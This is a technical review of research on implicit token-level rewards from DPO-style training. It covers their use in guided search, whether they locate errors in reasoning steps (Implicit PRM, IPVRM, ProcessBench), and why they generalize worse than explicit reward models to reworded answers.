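| Single greedy answer | 41.4 | 98 | 12.7 | 76 |
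| Several answers, reward model chooses | 52.3 | 500 | 50.6 | 684 |
| Breadth-first search, value network | 52.5 | 485 | 64.8 | 369 |
| Tree search, value network | 51.9 | 561 | 63.3 | 412 |
| ITS | 53.2 | 561 | 67.6 | 380 |
| Tree search with rollouts, value network | 47.8 | 3,400 | 71.3 | 670 |
| ITS with rollouts | 51.6 | 3,800 | 73.2 | 646 |

ITS matched or slightly exceeded the value-network searches. It doesn't need a value network, but it used about as many tokens to explore. On GSM8K, sampling several answers and using a reward model to pick one did almost as well with slightly fewer tokens.

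Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second language model increases computation and memory use. A smaller one can limit the increase. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 36.1 per cent without search, 39.8 per cent with a second model of the same size, and 37.9 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the second model.

Before answering, the rollout version of ITS generates eight responses to each test question and updates the second model on them. This adds half an hour to an hour of preparation, which a token count doesn't measure.

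## Do the rewards fall on the tokens that matter?

A search adds up rewards over many tokens, so it can choose well even if the rewards within a chunk fall on the wrong tokens. Locating an error in an answer is a harder test. The original evidence that DPO's token rewards can do this comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who in 2024 inserted errors into a few summaries and looked at which tokens lost reward.

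### The wrong salary

One of the summaries describes a Reddit post in which someone had been offered a job at $38,000 and wondered whether to negotiate. An accurate summary gives the offer as 38k and calls the job a great entry-level position. Rafailov and colleagues changed "38k" to "250k" and "entry level" to "management", then computed the token rewards in both versions with a DPO-tuned Pythia 2.8B and its reference model. The rewards changed mainly on the wrong salary and job level, while the other tokens kept roughly the same rewards.

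The wrong job level is the more informative error because "management" comes after the incorrect salary of 250k, which suits a manager. The token reward still flagged the word, so the first mistake had not made all the later scores unreliable. In two more altered summaries, the rewards flagged "busted knee", where the post was by a runner with shin splints, and "iPhone", where the post was about video cameras. The accurate summary had the higher total reward in all three pairs.

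An ideally trained model would produce the same pattern. Suppose the reference model writes the right salary 95 per cent of the time, a summary has a reward of 2 if the salary is right and 0 if it is wrong, and beta is 1. The soft value before the salary is then 1.96. The wrong figure has a token reward of −1.96, but the right one has only 0.04, because the soft value already reflects the high probability of the right salary.

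Rafailov and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and ask for a large-scale study. The paper doesn't compare the rewards with the reference model's probabilities alone, which might mark the same words, since any language model given the post will assign "250k" a low probability. It also doesn't test accurate but unusual wording, such as "38 grand", which would show whether the rewards respond to errors or to anything unexpected.

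### Are DPO's rewards nearly uniform?

A less favorable example comes from Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. The task is to arrange the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and give the first number in the new arrangement. Jiang and colleagues describe DPO's rewards for the preferred and rejected answers as nearly uniform across tokens, although DPO did penalize several wrong tokens, including "13". Their own method, DPO-BMC, penalized the wrong tokens more clearly and gave higher rewards to words such as "descending order". This is only one pair, and they use it to argue for their method over DPO.

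As the salary arithmetic shows, most tokens of a correct answer should have rewards close to zero, because the reference model would probably have written them anyway. Nearly uniform rewards are therefore not a fault in themselves. The phrase "descending order" repeats the prompt, so it is probably easy to predict, and a high reward there isn't obviously more accurate than a low one. Jiang and colleagues want the reward to measure how important a token is to the answer, but an advantage doesn't measure that. A more serious criticism is that some of the wrong tokens do not get lower rewards.

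DPO-BMC makes two changes to training. First, GPT-4 edits each rejected answer just enough to fix it, using the preferred answer as a guide, and the edited version takes the preferred answer's place. The two answers in a pair then differ mainly where the quality differs. The loss also multiplies the log-ratio of each differing token by

$$1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{p}, \delta\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model in training currently gives the token and $\delta$ is a cap, which worked best at around 3. A differing token with a probability of 0.5 therefore gets a weight of 3, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 4. All other tokens have a weight of 1.

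The edited pairs helped more than the weights. With Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 16.0 per cent for DPO, 17.7 with the weights alone, 20.6 with the edited pairs alone and 22.4 with both. This fits the coverage argument, because comparing two answers that differ in one place gives direct information about that place. The weights also have a theoretical drawback. When they are unequal across tokens, the soft values of intermediate prefixes no longer cancel from the sum, so even a perfectly trained model's log-ratios would not be advantages.

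Jiang and colleagues also found that, during DPO training, the model gave the first token of a wrong passage in a rejected answer a low probability and the following tokens much higher ones. For example, "position" is likely once "management" has appeared. These are probabilities, not log-ratios, but an advantage should behave similarly. Token rewards used to find errors should therefore dip where a mistake begins, rather than stay low on every word of it.

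### The rewards shift during training

Token rewards also depend on when training stops. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 examples and measured its token rewards on 200 samples at 15 points during training. They ranked tokens by the absolute value of their rewards. Only 56 per cent of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were also in the top fifth late in training. Random rankings would give 20 per cent, so some of the early ranking lasts, but much of it changes.

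The ranking settled as training went on. Zhao and colleagues infer that the noise found in token rewards comes from early training and is not an inherent limitation. They are referring to Hongzhan Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that implicit rewards can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. The inference is weak because the measurement compares each checkpoint with the final one, so the similarity must reach 100 per cent at the end of training whether or not the final ranking is right.

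In their measurements, a token's reward fluctuated more over the second half of training where the reference model's next-token probabilities were more spread out (rank correlation 0.86). The relationship was weaker among tokens with large rewards. A moderate dip in reward is therefore weaker evidence of an error where many continuations were plausible than in predictable text.

Se-DPO applies these findings with a small network that computes each token's weight from the size of its reward and the spread of the reference model's predictions, and keeps updating the weights during training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.8 per cent to 50.6, although the MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. A version that froze the weights about 4 per cent of the way through training reached only 41.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. The token rewards were still small at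 that point, so this result doesn't show that fixed weights from a fully trained DPO model would also do poorly. The win rates also don't show whether the largest weights fell on words that a person would consider important.

### Learning from right and wrong solutions

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because people can mark the step at which a solution goes wrong. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one usually requires labels for individual steps. Yuan and colleagues' method of fitting the log-ratio to right-or-wrong labels, called Implicit PRM, avoids this. With $o = 1$ for a correct solution, $o = 0$ for an incorrect one and $\hat r(x,y)$ for the total token reward, the loss is

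$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,o \log \sigma(\hat r(x,y)) + (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat r(x,y))\big)\big].$$

This is ordinary yes-or-no classification. It pushes the total up for correct solutions and down for incorrect ones.

There are two ways to turn token rewards into a step score. Yuan and colleagues apply the logistic function to the running total at the end of the step and interpret the result as the probability that the step is correct. Gao and colleagues apply it to the sum over the step's own tokens. Suppose the token rewards in four steps add up to 1.0, 0.8, −0.9 and 0.3. The running totals are 1.0, 1.8, 0.9 and 1.2, which all give probabilities above 70 per cent, so no step looks wrong. The second method gives the third step 29 per cent, so it stands out.

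### Training the score of every prefix

Like the DPO loss, Implicit PRM's loss depends only on the total reward of each response, so it doesn't determine how that total is divided among the tokens. Suppose two solutions share their first two steps, but one makes an algebra error in the third and ends with the wrong answer. That solution's low rewards could fall on the algebra error or on the last line, where the wrong answer appears.

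Gao and colleagues remove much of this freedom with their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM). It scores a prefix by its average token reward so far,

$$\bar v(t) = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

and trains every prefix of a solution to predict the solution's final label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(o \log \sigma(\bar v(t) - m) + (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v(t)+m)\big)\Big)\right].$$

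With the margin $m$ set to 5, the loss pushes the scores for prefixes of correct solutions above 5 and those for prefixes of incorrect solutions below −5. In the algebra example, the shared steps receive both labels, and if the solutions are equally long, the loss there is lowest at a score of zero. From the third step onward, each solution has its own label, so the scores should separate immediately. This moves the blame from the last line towards the error. The training target is also much closer to the model's later use, which is scoring unfinished solutions.

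The labels are crude, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They mark faulty prefixes as successful if the solution later recovers from the error, and they mark a sound opening as a failure if the solution later goes wrong. These mistakes would average out with many solutions per problem, but the training set has only one correct and one incorrect solution for each, so the network has to average them out by learning across different problems.

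Averaging over the prefix has a side effect on the token rewards themselves. The running total is $t\,\bar v(t)$, so the reward of token $t$ is

$$\bar v(t) + (t-1)\big(\bar v(t) - \bar v(t-1)\big).$$

If the prefix score falls to −3 after an error and stays there, every later token has a reward of −3, even though the solution's chance of success has stopped falling. This doesn't interfere with finding the first error, but it makes the later steps look worse than they are.

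### Finding the first wrong step

In ProcessBench, a test that Chujie Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, a model reads step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and has to identify the earliest wrong step in each or conclude that every step is correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, so a model that never finds an error scores zero.

Gao and colleagues compared five ways of scoring steps, starting from the same fine-tuned models. One, Q-RM, from Hongzhan Chen and colleagues, is an explicit reward model for single tokens, trained on preference pairs. Another, EndoRM, takes its token scores from the fine-tuned model without reward training. Gao and colleagues also used each method to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 complete solutions to problems from two other collections, MATH-500 and Minerva-Math. The table gives average F1 for finding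 the first wrong step and average accuracy for best-of-N, in per cent.

| Starting model | Test | DPO | Implicit PRM | EndoRM | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | First wrong step | 27.8 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Best-of-N | 26.3 | 25.1 | 21.2 | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | First wrong step | 27.5 | 27.9 | 30.2 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Best-of-N | 7.7 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
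| Llama-3.2-3B | First wrong step | 31.9 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Best-of-N | 19.9 | 20.3 | 15.9 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | First wrong step | 42.4 | 42.2 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Best-of-N | 46.7 | 46.7 | 40.5 | 47.3 | 46.8 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, IPVRM beat DPO by 11.3 points at finding the first wrong step but by only 1.8 points at choosing a complete solution. On Qwen3-8B, the best-of-N results for DPO, Implicit PRM and IPVRM were nearly identical. Good best-of-N results are therefore weak evidence that a model's token rewards can locate an error.

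On the two smallest models, EndoRM, which has no reward training, located errors better than DPO and Implicit PRM did, but it was the worst of the five at best-of-N. For those models, training on whole answers made the log-ratio better than an untrained score at ranking solutions, but not at finding the mistakes in them.

IPVRM leads Q-RM by less than one point on three of the four models. Gao and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so leads that small could be due to chance. More importantly, a log-ratio trained only on right-or-wrong labels kept up with an explicit token-level reward model. This supports their view that the weakness of DPO and Implicit PRM comes from the training objective, not the log-ratio itself.

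These F1 scores use the sum of the rewards on each step's own tokens. If steps are scored by running totals instead, as Yuan and colleagues do, the average F1 on Qwen3-0.6B falls to 23.2 for DPO, 23.8 for Implicit PRM and 32.1 for IPVRM. The drop is surprising for IPVRM, which learns from prefix scores, so IPVRM has reduced the mismatch between training and use but not removed it. The averaging in those prefix scores may explain the drop. Suppose the first 100 tokens have an average reward of 2, for a total of 200, and a flawed step of 20 tokens brings the average down to 1.5. The running total is still high at 180, but the step's own sum is −20.

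### Model size, text format or the task itself?

DPO's disadvantage shrank from 11.3 points on Qwen3-0.6B to 3.2 on Qwen3-8B, but it barely changed between the Llama models, at 6.5 points with 1 billion parameters and 6.4 with 3 billion. The Qwen gap may have shrunk because larger models generalize better from one problem to another, and so learn to divide credit sensibly from totals alone. The two Qwen models were also trained differently, since supervised fine-tuning of the larger one updated only a small set of added parameters. With only four models tested, none above 8 billion parameters, it's unclear whether the gap would vanish at larger scale.

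Gao and colleagues emphasize text format instead. The reward models were trained on solutions with tags such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY, and the best-of-N candidates had the same tags. ProcessBench solutions have a different layout, so a log-ratio that relied on surface wording would do worse there. However, ProcessBench is also a different task from best-of-N. Testing the models on tagged solutions with labeled errors would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

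Another of their experiments suggests that the task matters too. Giving early prefixes more weight in IPVRM's loss raised F1 on Qwen3-0.6B from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2 to 43.1 per cent. Giving late prefixes more weight lowered F1 to 37.2 and raised accuracy to 46.5 per cent. All three versions learned from text in the same format, so format alone can't explain why a model does well on one test and badly on the other.

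IPVRM also differs from Implicit PRM in its margin, its averaging over the prefix and its beta, which is 10 instead of 0.05. Without the margin, its F1 fell to 37.0, still 11.6 points above Implicit PRM's, so the margin accounts for little of the improvement. Gao and colleagues don't report a version that keeps the averaging but trains only on the complete solution, which would show how much of the improvement comes from supervising every prefix.

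Even perfect prefix values would not score 100 per cent on ProcessBench, because its labels mark wrong steps, whereas a value measures the chance of reaching the right answer. An arithmetic slip that the model usually corrects barely lowers that chance, while a correct but pointless detour may lower it a lot.

### How much does a single token's reward predict?

A step can contain dozens of tokens, so ProcessBench doesn't test individual token rewards. To test these separately, Gao and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B. They cut solutions to MATH-500 problems at random points, took the five most probable next tokens at each point and had the model complete the solution once from each, which gave 2,500 branches. The correlation between IPVRM's reward for the token and the correctness of the finished solution was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The value of the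 whole prefix predicted correctness better. It was higher for a successful branch than for a failed one 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against token rewards than it seems, because most single tokens hardly affect the outcome. Suppose a third of the branches succeed and the choice of token typically changes the chance of success by 2 percentage points. Even a perfect token reward would then have a correlation of only about 0.04 with the result of one completion. A fair test would need many completions from each token. Until someone runs one, token rewards have better support for steps and prefixes than for single tokens.

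### Indirect evidence from reinforcement learning

Researchers also use token rewards to train models. RTO, from Han Zhong and colleagues, uses the log-ratios of a DPO model as token rewards in PPO. PRIME, from Ganqu Cui and colleagues, gets its token rewards from Implicit PRM, which it keeps retraining on the policy's latest answers. If the rewards fall on the right tokens, they should help a model learn which parts of an answer to change.

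Gao and colleagues directly compared training with and without token rewards, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. One version was trained only on whether the final answer was correct, while others also used token rewards from DPO or IPVRM. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five sets of mathematics problems.

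| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Final answer only | With DPO token rewards | With IPVRM token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 |

DPO's token rewards helped two models and hurt two. IPVRM's helped all four, but the gain on Llama-3.2-3B was only 0.1 points. PRIME did better than the version without token rewards on both Qwen models and worse on both Llama models.

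This order matches the ProcessBench results, but it is weak evidence about individual tokens. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so accurate token rewards should mainly speed up learning, and many other details of training also affect how fast a model learns. One is how the reward model is updated as the policy changes. IPVRM's updates correct for each problem's difficulty and for rare outcomes. A related comparison on Qwen3-0.6B used training that also adjusted the probabilities of likely tokens the model hadn't chosen. Replacing Implicit PRM with IPVRM raised average accuracy from 14.7 to 15.4 per cent, and adding the correction raised it to 16.7, so the correction contributed more than the change of reward model.

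### When is a likelihood ratio a value?

Underneath these experiments lies the assumption that a ratio of two probabilities says something about the chance of success. There is a case in which this is exactly true. Let $C$ stand for the finished answer being correct, and suppose the tuned model writes just as the reference model would if we threw away all its incorrect answers. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(C \mid s, a)}{P(C \mid s)}.$$

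A token that doubles the chance of success is then twice as probable after tuning as before. Multiplying these ratios over the tokens in a prefix gives the chance of success after the prefix divided by the chance at the prompt.

Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem 10 per cent of the time. Good opening steps raise the chance to 70 per cent, and then an error cuts it to 20. The flawed step scores ln(20/70) = −1.25, but the running total is still positive at ln(20/10) = 0.69, because the solution is still more promising than a fresh start. In this ideal case, the running total shows whether the whole attempt is better than average, and only the step's own sum shows whether that step helped. This is another reason to score steps on their own tokens when looking for errors.

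Implicit PRM's loss would produce this ideal model if the training data contained every answer the reference model might write, in the proportions it would write them. The loss falls whenever probability moves from incorrect answers to correct ones, and it is lowest when the probability of every correct answer has risen by the same factor. Even then, the logistic function of the total reward is not the probability that an answer is correct. If beta is 0.05 and the reference model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time, the total reward for a correct answer would be 0.05 × ln 2.5, or 0.046. The logistic function turns this into 51 per cent, although the answer is certainly correct.

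IPVRM has the same difficulty with easy problems as Implicit PRM, because a tuned model can't make every continuation more probable at once. Gao and colleagues largely avoid this difficulty by training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem. They treat the resulting score as a way to tell good prefixes from bad ones, not as a calibrated probability.

If the correct answers come from a writer other than the reference model, the ratio has a second factor, which is how much more often that writer uses the token than the reference model does. A tag or heading that is ten times as common in the other writer's text would have a log-ratio of 2.3, even if it has no effect on whether the answer is right. Much preference data comes from other writers. The answers in UltraFeedback, which Jiang and colleagues used for their instruction-following experiments, come from a variety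 of language models, so a log-ratio trained on them can reflect the habits of the better models as well as the quality of their answers.

A value also depends on which model will continue the text, as it did when small models guided a larger one. Gao and colleagues therefore keep retraining IPVRM on new solutions while the policy learns.

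## Do the rewards hold up on unfamiliar wording?

A search scores text that was not in the training pairs, often text from a different model. Whether we can trust those scores depends partly on how the program computes a reward from the network. That method is also nearly the only difference between implicit rewards and explicit reward models.

### Two ways to read a reward from one network

A language model predicts the next token in two stages. A large network first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden representation, $h$. A matrix with one row per token then turns $h$ into logits. Each token's logit is the inner product of its row with $h$, which the model computes by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results.

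An explicit reward model keeps the large network but replaces the matrix with a single row, $u$. Its reward for an answer is

$$r_{\text{ex}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle,$$

where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of the prompt and the complete answer. An implicit reward model keeps the matrix, because its log-ratio needs token probabilities.

An explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward can start from the same language model, learn from the same comparisons and minimize the same Bradley-Terry loss, which is the DPO loss when the reward is a log-ratio. In principle, they can also express the same preferences. Any difference in their accuracy on new answers must therefore come from how each one generalizes from limited training data.

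### How large is the gap?

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on one of three preference datasets. They tested each model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on five other datasets. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

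On held-out preference pairs from the training dataset, implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate, averaging 76.7 and 76.6 per cent. On the other datasets the averages were 63.5 per cent for implicit rewards and 66.3 for explicit ones, and the explicit model was more accurate in over 90 per cent of the comparisons between the two. Lin and colleagues report that using implicit rewards lowered accuracy by 3 points on average and 7 at most.

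Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the answers, so two other tests changed them one at a time. In the first, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3 models wrote the answers. Implicit rewards did worse in both tests.

Implicit rewards sometimes did better. When Gemma-2B was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots, implicit rewards ranked UltraFeedback answers slightly better than the explicit model did (67.0 per cent against 66.2). They also had the higher average on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models (60.1 against 56.3). With either of the other two training datasets, the explicit model led by 6 or 7 points.

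Nathan Lambert and colleagues, who built RewardBench, and Gokul Swamy and colleagues, among others, have seen the same general pattern. For a newer test, *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote prompts that each made one of the four the right choice. For example, a formal, terse definition of armed robbery suits a request for legal wording, but not a workshop for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family chose correctly in 62.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 55.4 per cent for the family's DPO model. Both have the same 8-billion-parameter base, but Zhou and Li don't show that they had the same training data, so the difference in how the two models produce rewards may not explain the whole gap.

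### Does ranking answers require learning to write them?

One explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model must learn to write correct answers as well as recognize them, because raising the reward of an answer also raises the probability of writing it. Writing a correct answer is often harder than recognizing one, which is all an explicit reward model has to do.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject this explanation. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt. They prove that an implicit reward can place every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if

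$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

The proof builds such a model by multiplying the reference probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. A factor of 2 is enough to rank every pair of answers correctly, but if the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the new model still solves it only about twice in a million.

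The bound is less informative for wide margins. At $\beta = 0.01$, which Razin and colleagues use in their experiments, a margin of 0.1 allows a factor of about 22,000, which would let the same model succeed 2 per cent of the time. But accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, which is right whenever the margin is positive.

Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles to check that ordinary training can produce such a model. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route, and tested it on 200 more. The implicit model reached a test accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit model 0.980. When used to generate a route for each of the 1,200 networks,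 the implicit model never produced a valid one.

Even with zero successes in 1,200 attempts, the model's true success rate could be as high as about 0.25 per cent. If the network had only one cycle, a random ordering of the points would succeed about once in 180,000 attempts, so training may have helped considerably. Still, a model that almost never writes a valid route could recognize one more than 99 per cent of the time, and this is enough to support the argument.

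Swamy and colleagues argued that DPO usually falls short of RLHF because, in many practical tasks, checking an answer is easier than writing one. Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain differences between the language models the two methods produce, but their own result concerns the accuracy of the rewards.

### Why synonyms can lose reward

The explanation that Razin and colleagues defend starts from a single training step. Suppose the step uses a comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$, and we want to know what it does to the reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the change is approximately

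$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta g\, \big\langle \nabla r(\bar x,\bar y),\ \nabla r(x,y_w) - \nabla r(x,y_l) \big\rangle,$$

where $g = \sigma(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w))$ is the usual weight on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and $\nabla r$ is the gradient, which lists how sensitive a reward is to each parameter.

To make the gradients readable, Razin and colleagues hold the large network fixed and train only the read-out. The explicit model's gradient is then just the hidden representation, so

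$$\Delta r_{\text{ex}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g\, \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\ h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \rangle.$$

An answer gains reward if its representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected answer's. The wording affects the reward only through the representation. Since these representations are known to capture meaning, an answer can gain reward even if it shares no words with the preferred one.

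For the implicit model, every token of the new answer interacts with every token of the two training answers. The pair formed by token $i$ of the new answer and token $j$ of the preferred answer $y_w$ contributes the inner product of the representations of their prefixes, multiplied by

$$c_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_i = y_{w,j}] - q_j(\bar y_i) - p_i(y_{w,j}) + \sum_v p_i(v)\, q_j(v).$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The rejected answer contributes in the same way with a minus sign, and the total is multiplied by $\eta g \beta^2$.

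The coefficient $c_{ij}$ is positive when the tokens match. When they differ, the two middle terms can make it negative. These terms are largest when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms.

For example, suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 40 per cent of the time, "sure" 40 per cent, "no" 10 per cent and "never" 10 per cent, each a single token. One training step uses a pair in which "yes" is preferred to "no". For the explicit model, suppose one entry of the representation measures agreement (1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", −1 for "no" and −0.9 for "never"), and "yes" and "no" have the same values in every other entry. The two columns of changes use different units, so only the signs and the order within each column matter.

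| Answer | Role in the comparison | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | preferred | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| sure | absent | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| never | absent | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| no | rejected | −1.3 | −2.0 |

The step raises the logit of "yes", lowers that of "no" and leaves those of "sure" and "never" unchanged. Because "yes" was more probable than "no", the two words left out of the comparison lose probability. "Sure" loses as much reward as "never", although it means the same as the preferred answer.

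Two good wordings compete for reward because the probabilities must sum to one. The prefix identity, which keeps the scores of partial and complete answers consistent, depends on the same constraint. A network that represents the wordings' meanings well can offset this competition by changing its representations during training, which the simplified analysis leaves out.

### What happens with tokens that never appeared in training?

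Razin and colleagues prove a theorem about the mechanism for a restricted case. They assume that the large network stays fixed, every training answer is one token long, both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. The test answers are also single tokens, none of which appear in the training answers.

Under these assumptions, the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50 per cent throughout training, however good the representations are. Each training step changes only the matrix rows of the two tokens it compares, so the logits of unseen tokens stay the same. Rescaling the probabilities shifts the log-probabilities of all unseen tokens at a prefix by the same amount. Any two unseen tokens at that prefix therefore start with equal rewards and keep them, and the accuracy measure counts a tie as half right.

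The explicit model can do better. After enough training, it correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly, where $u^*$ is the shortest row that separates all the training pairs by a margin of at least 1. Which test pairs this covers depends on the representations. If they placed "sure" next to "no", the explicit model could get the pair wrong too.

The assumptions almost guarantee the failure, since under them the model can't learn anything about an unseen token. In practice, answers share most of their common tokens, and training changes the whole network. The problem is also specific to new answers. Shawn Im and Yixuan Li proved, under similar assumptions, that implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts when the possible answers stay the same.

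### Agreeing in other words

To test the mechanism without these restrictions, Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters of four models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters each) to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The replies used four ways of agreeing, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four of disagreeing, such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of model ranked these replies perfectly, including on new statements.

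They then changed the wording of agreement to "My response would be certainly" or "My response would be absolutely", and of disagreement to "I lean toward not really" or "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still scored 100 per cent. The implicit models fell to about 2 per cent, so they nearly always gave disagreement the higher reward.

Unfamiliar words alone don't explain a score so far below guessing. Part of the reason may be the word "My", which opened two of the four rejected answers in training, none of the preferred ones, and both of the reworded agreements. A model that had learned to penalize "My" at the start of an answer would rank the new pairs backwards. This would be a clear case of relying on surface wording, which the explicit models didn't do. But it also suggests that the 2 per cent score depends on the rewordings that happened to be used, and that others might have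 given a very different result.

### Six models on chat, mathematics and code

The main experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each, once on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and once on 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. Of 40 paraphrases checked by hand, 39 kept the original meaning.

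The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the six models and three training runs of each.

| Test set | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
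| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones on the original test answers and on all three reworded versions. The implicit models were 10.6 points behind on the original answers, and rewording did not noticeably widen that gap. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both, 6.5 points for explicit models and 6.7 for implicit ones. Translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models but only about 3 for the implicit ones. These results support a slightly different conclusion from that of Razin and colleagues, who say that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording.

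Paraphrasing does seem to hurt implicit rewards more than explicit ones if we measure accuracy from the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Implicit rewards lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing, while explicit rewards lost about a quarter. Translation hurt the explicit models more on this measure too.

Razin and colleagues explain the gap on the original answers by noting that test answers also use different words from training answers, even within the same dataset. This explanation fits their theory, but Lin and colleagues found gaps of under 3 points on the same kind of test after training on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback samples. Scarce training data may therefore account for much of the 10.6-point gap, because a small dataset leaves more words without any training signal.

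The clearest evidence against implicit rewards comes from models trained on mathematics. Explicit and implicit reward models both scored about 97 per cent on new problems from RewardMATH, but on RewardBench's mathematics problems the explicit models scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit ones 51.5 per cent. Razin and colleagues treat the move from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a change of wording within one subject, although the two collections may also differ in their problems and in the kinds of mistake they contain.

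They also ruled out some other causes. Both kinds of model fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, so the implicit models had not simply learned less from them. The pattern held across different learning rates and values of beta, and on Llama-3.1-8B it also held after two changes to the rewards. One change gave the explicit model the average of the answer's token representations instead of the last token's, and the other removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

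Another variant asks the language model whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It scored 66.7 per cent on the paraphrases, close to the explicit models' 68.7. This variant still uses the token matrix, but always for the same word, so the weakness seems to come from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own words.

### Where implicit rewards did better

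After training on chat, implicit rewards beat explicit ones by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and by 8 on code. After training on mathematics, implicit rewards led by 14 points on code. Reliance on wording doesn't explain these wins, and Razin and colleagues don't establish what does.

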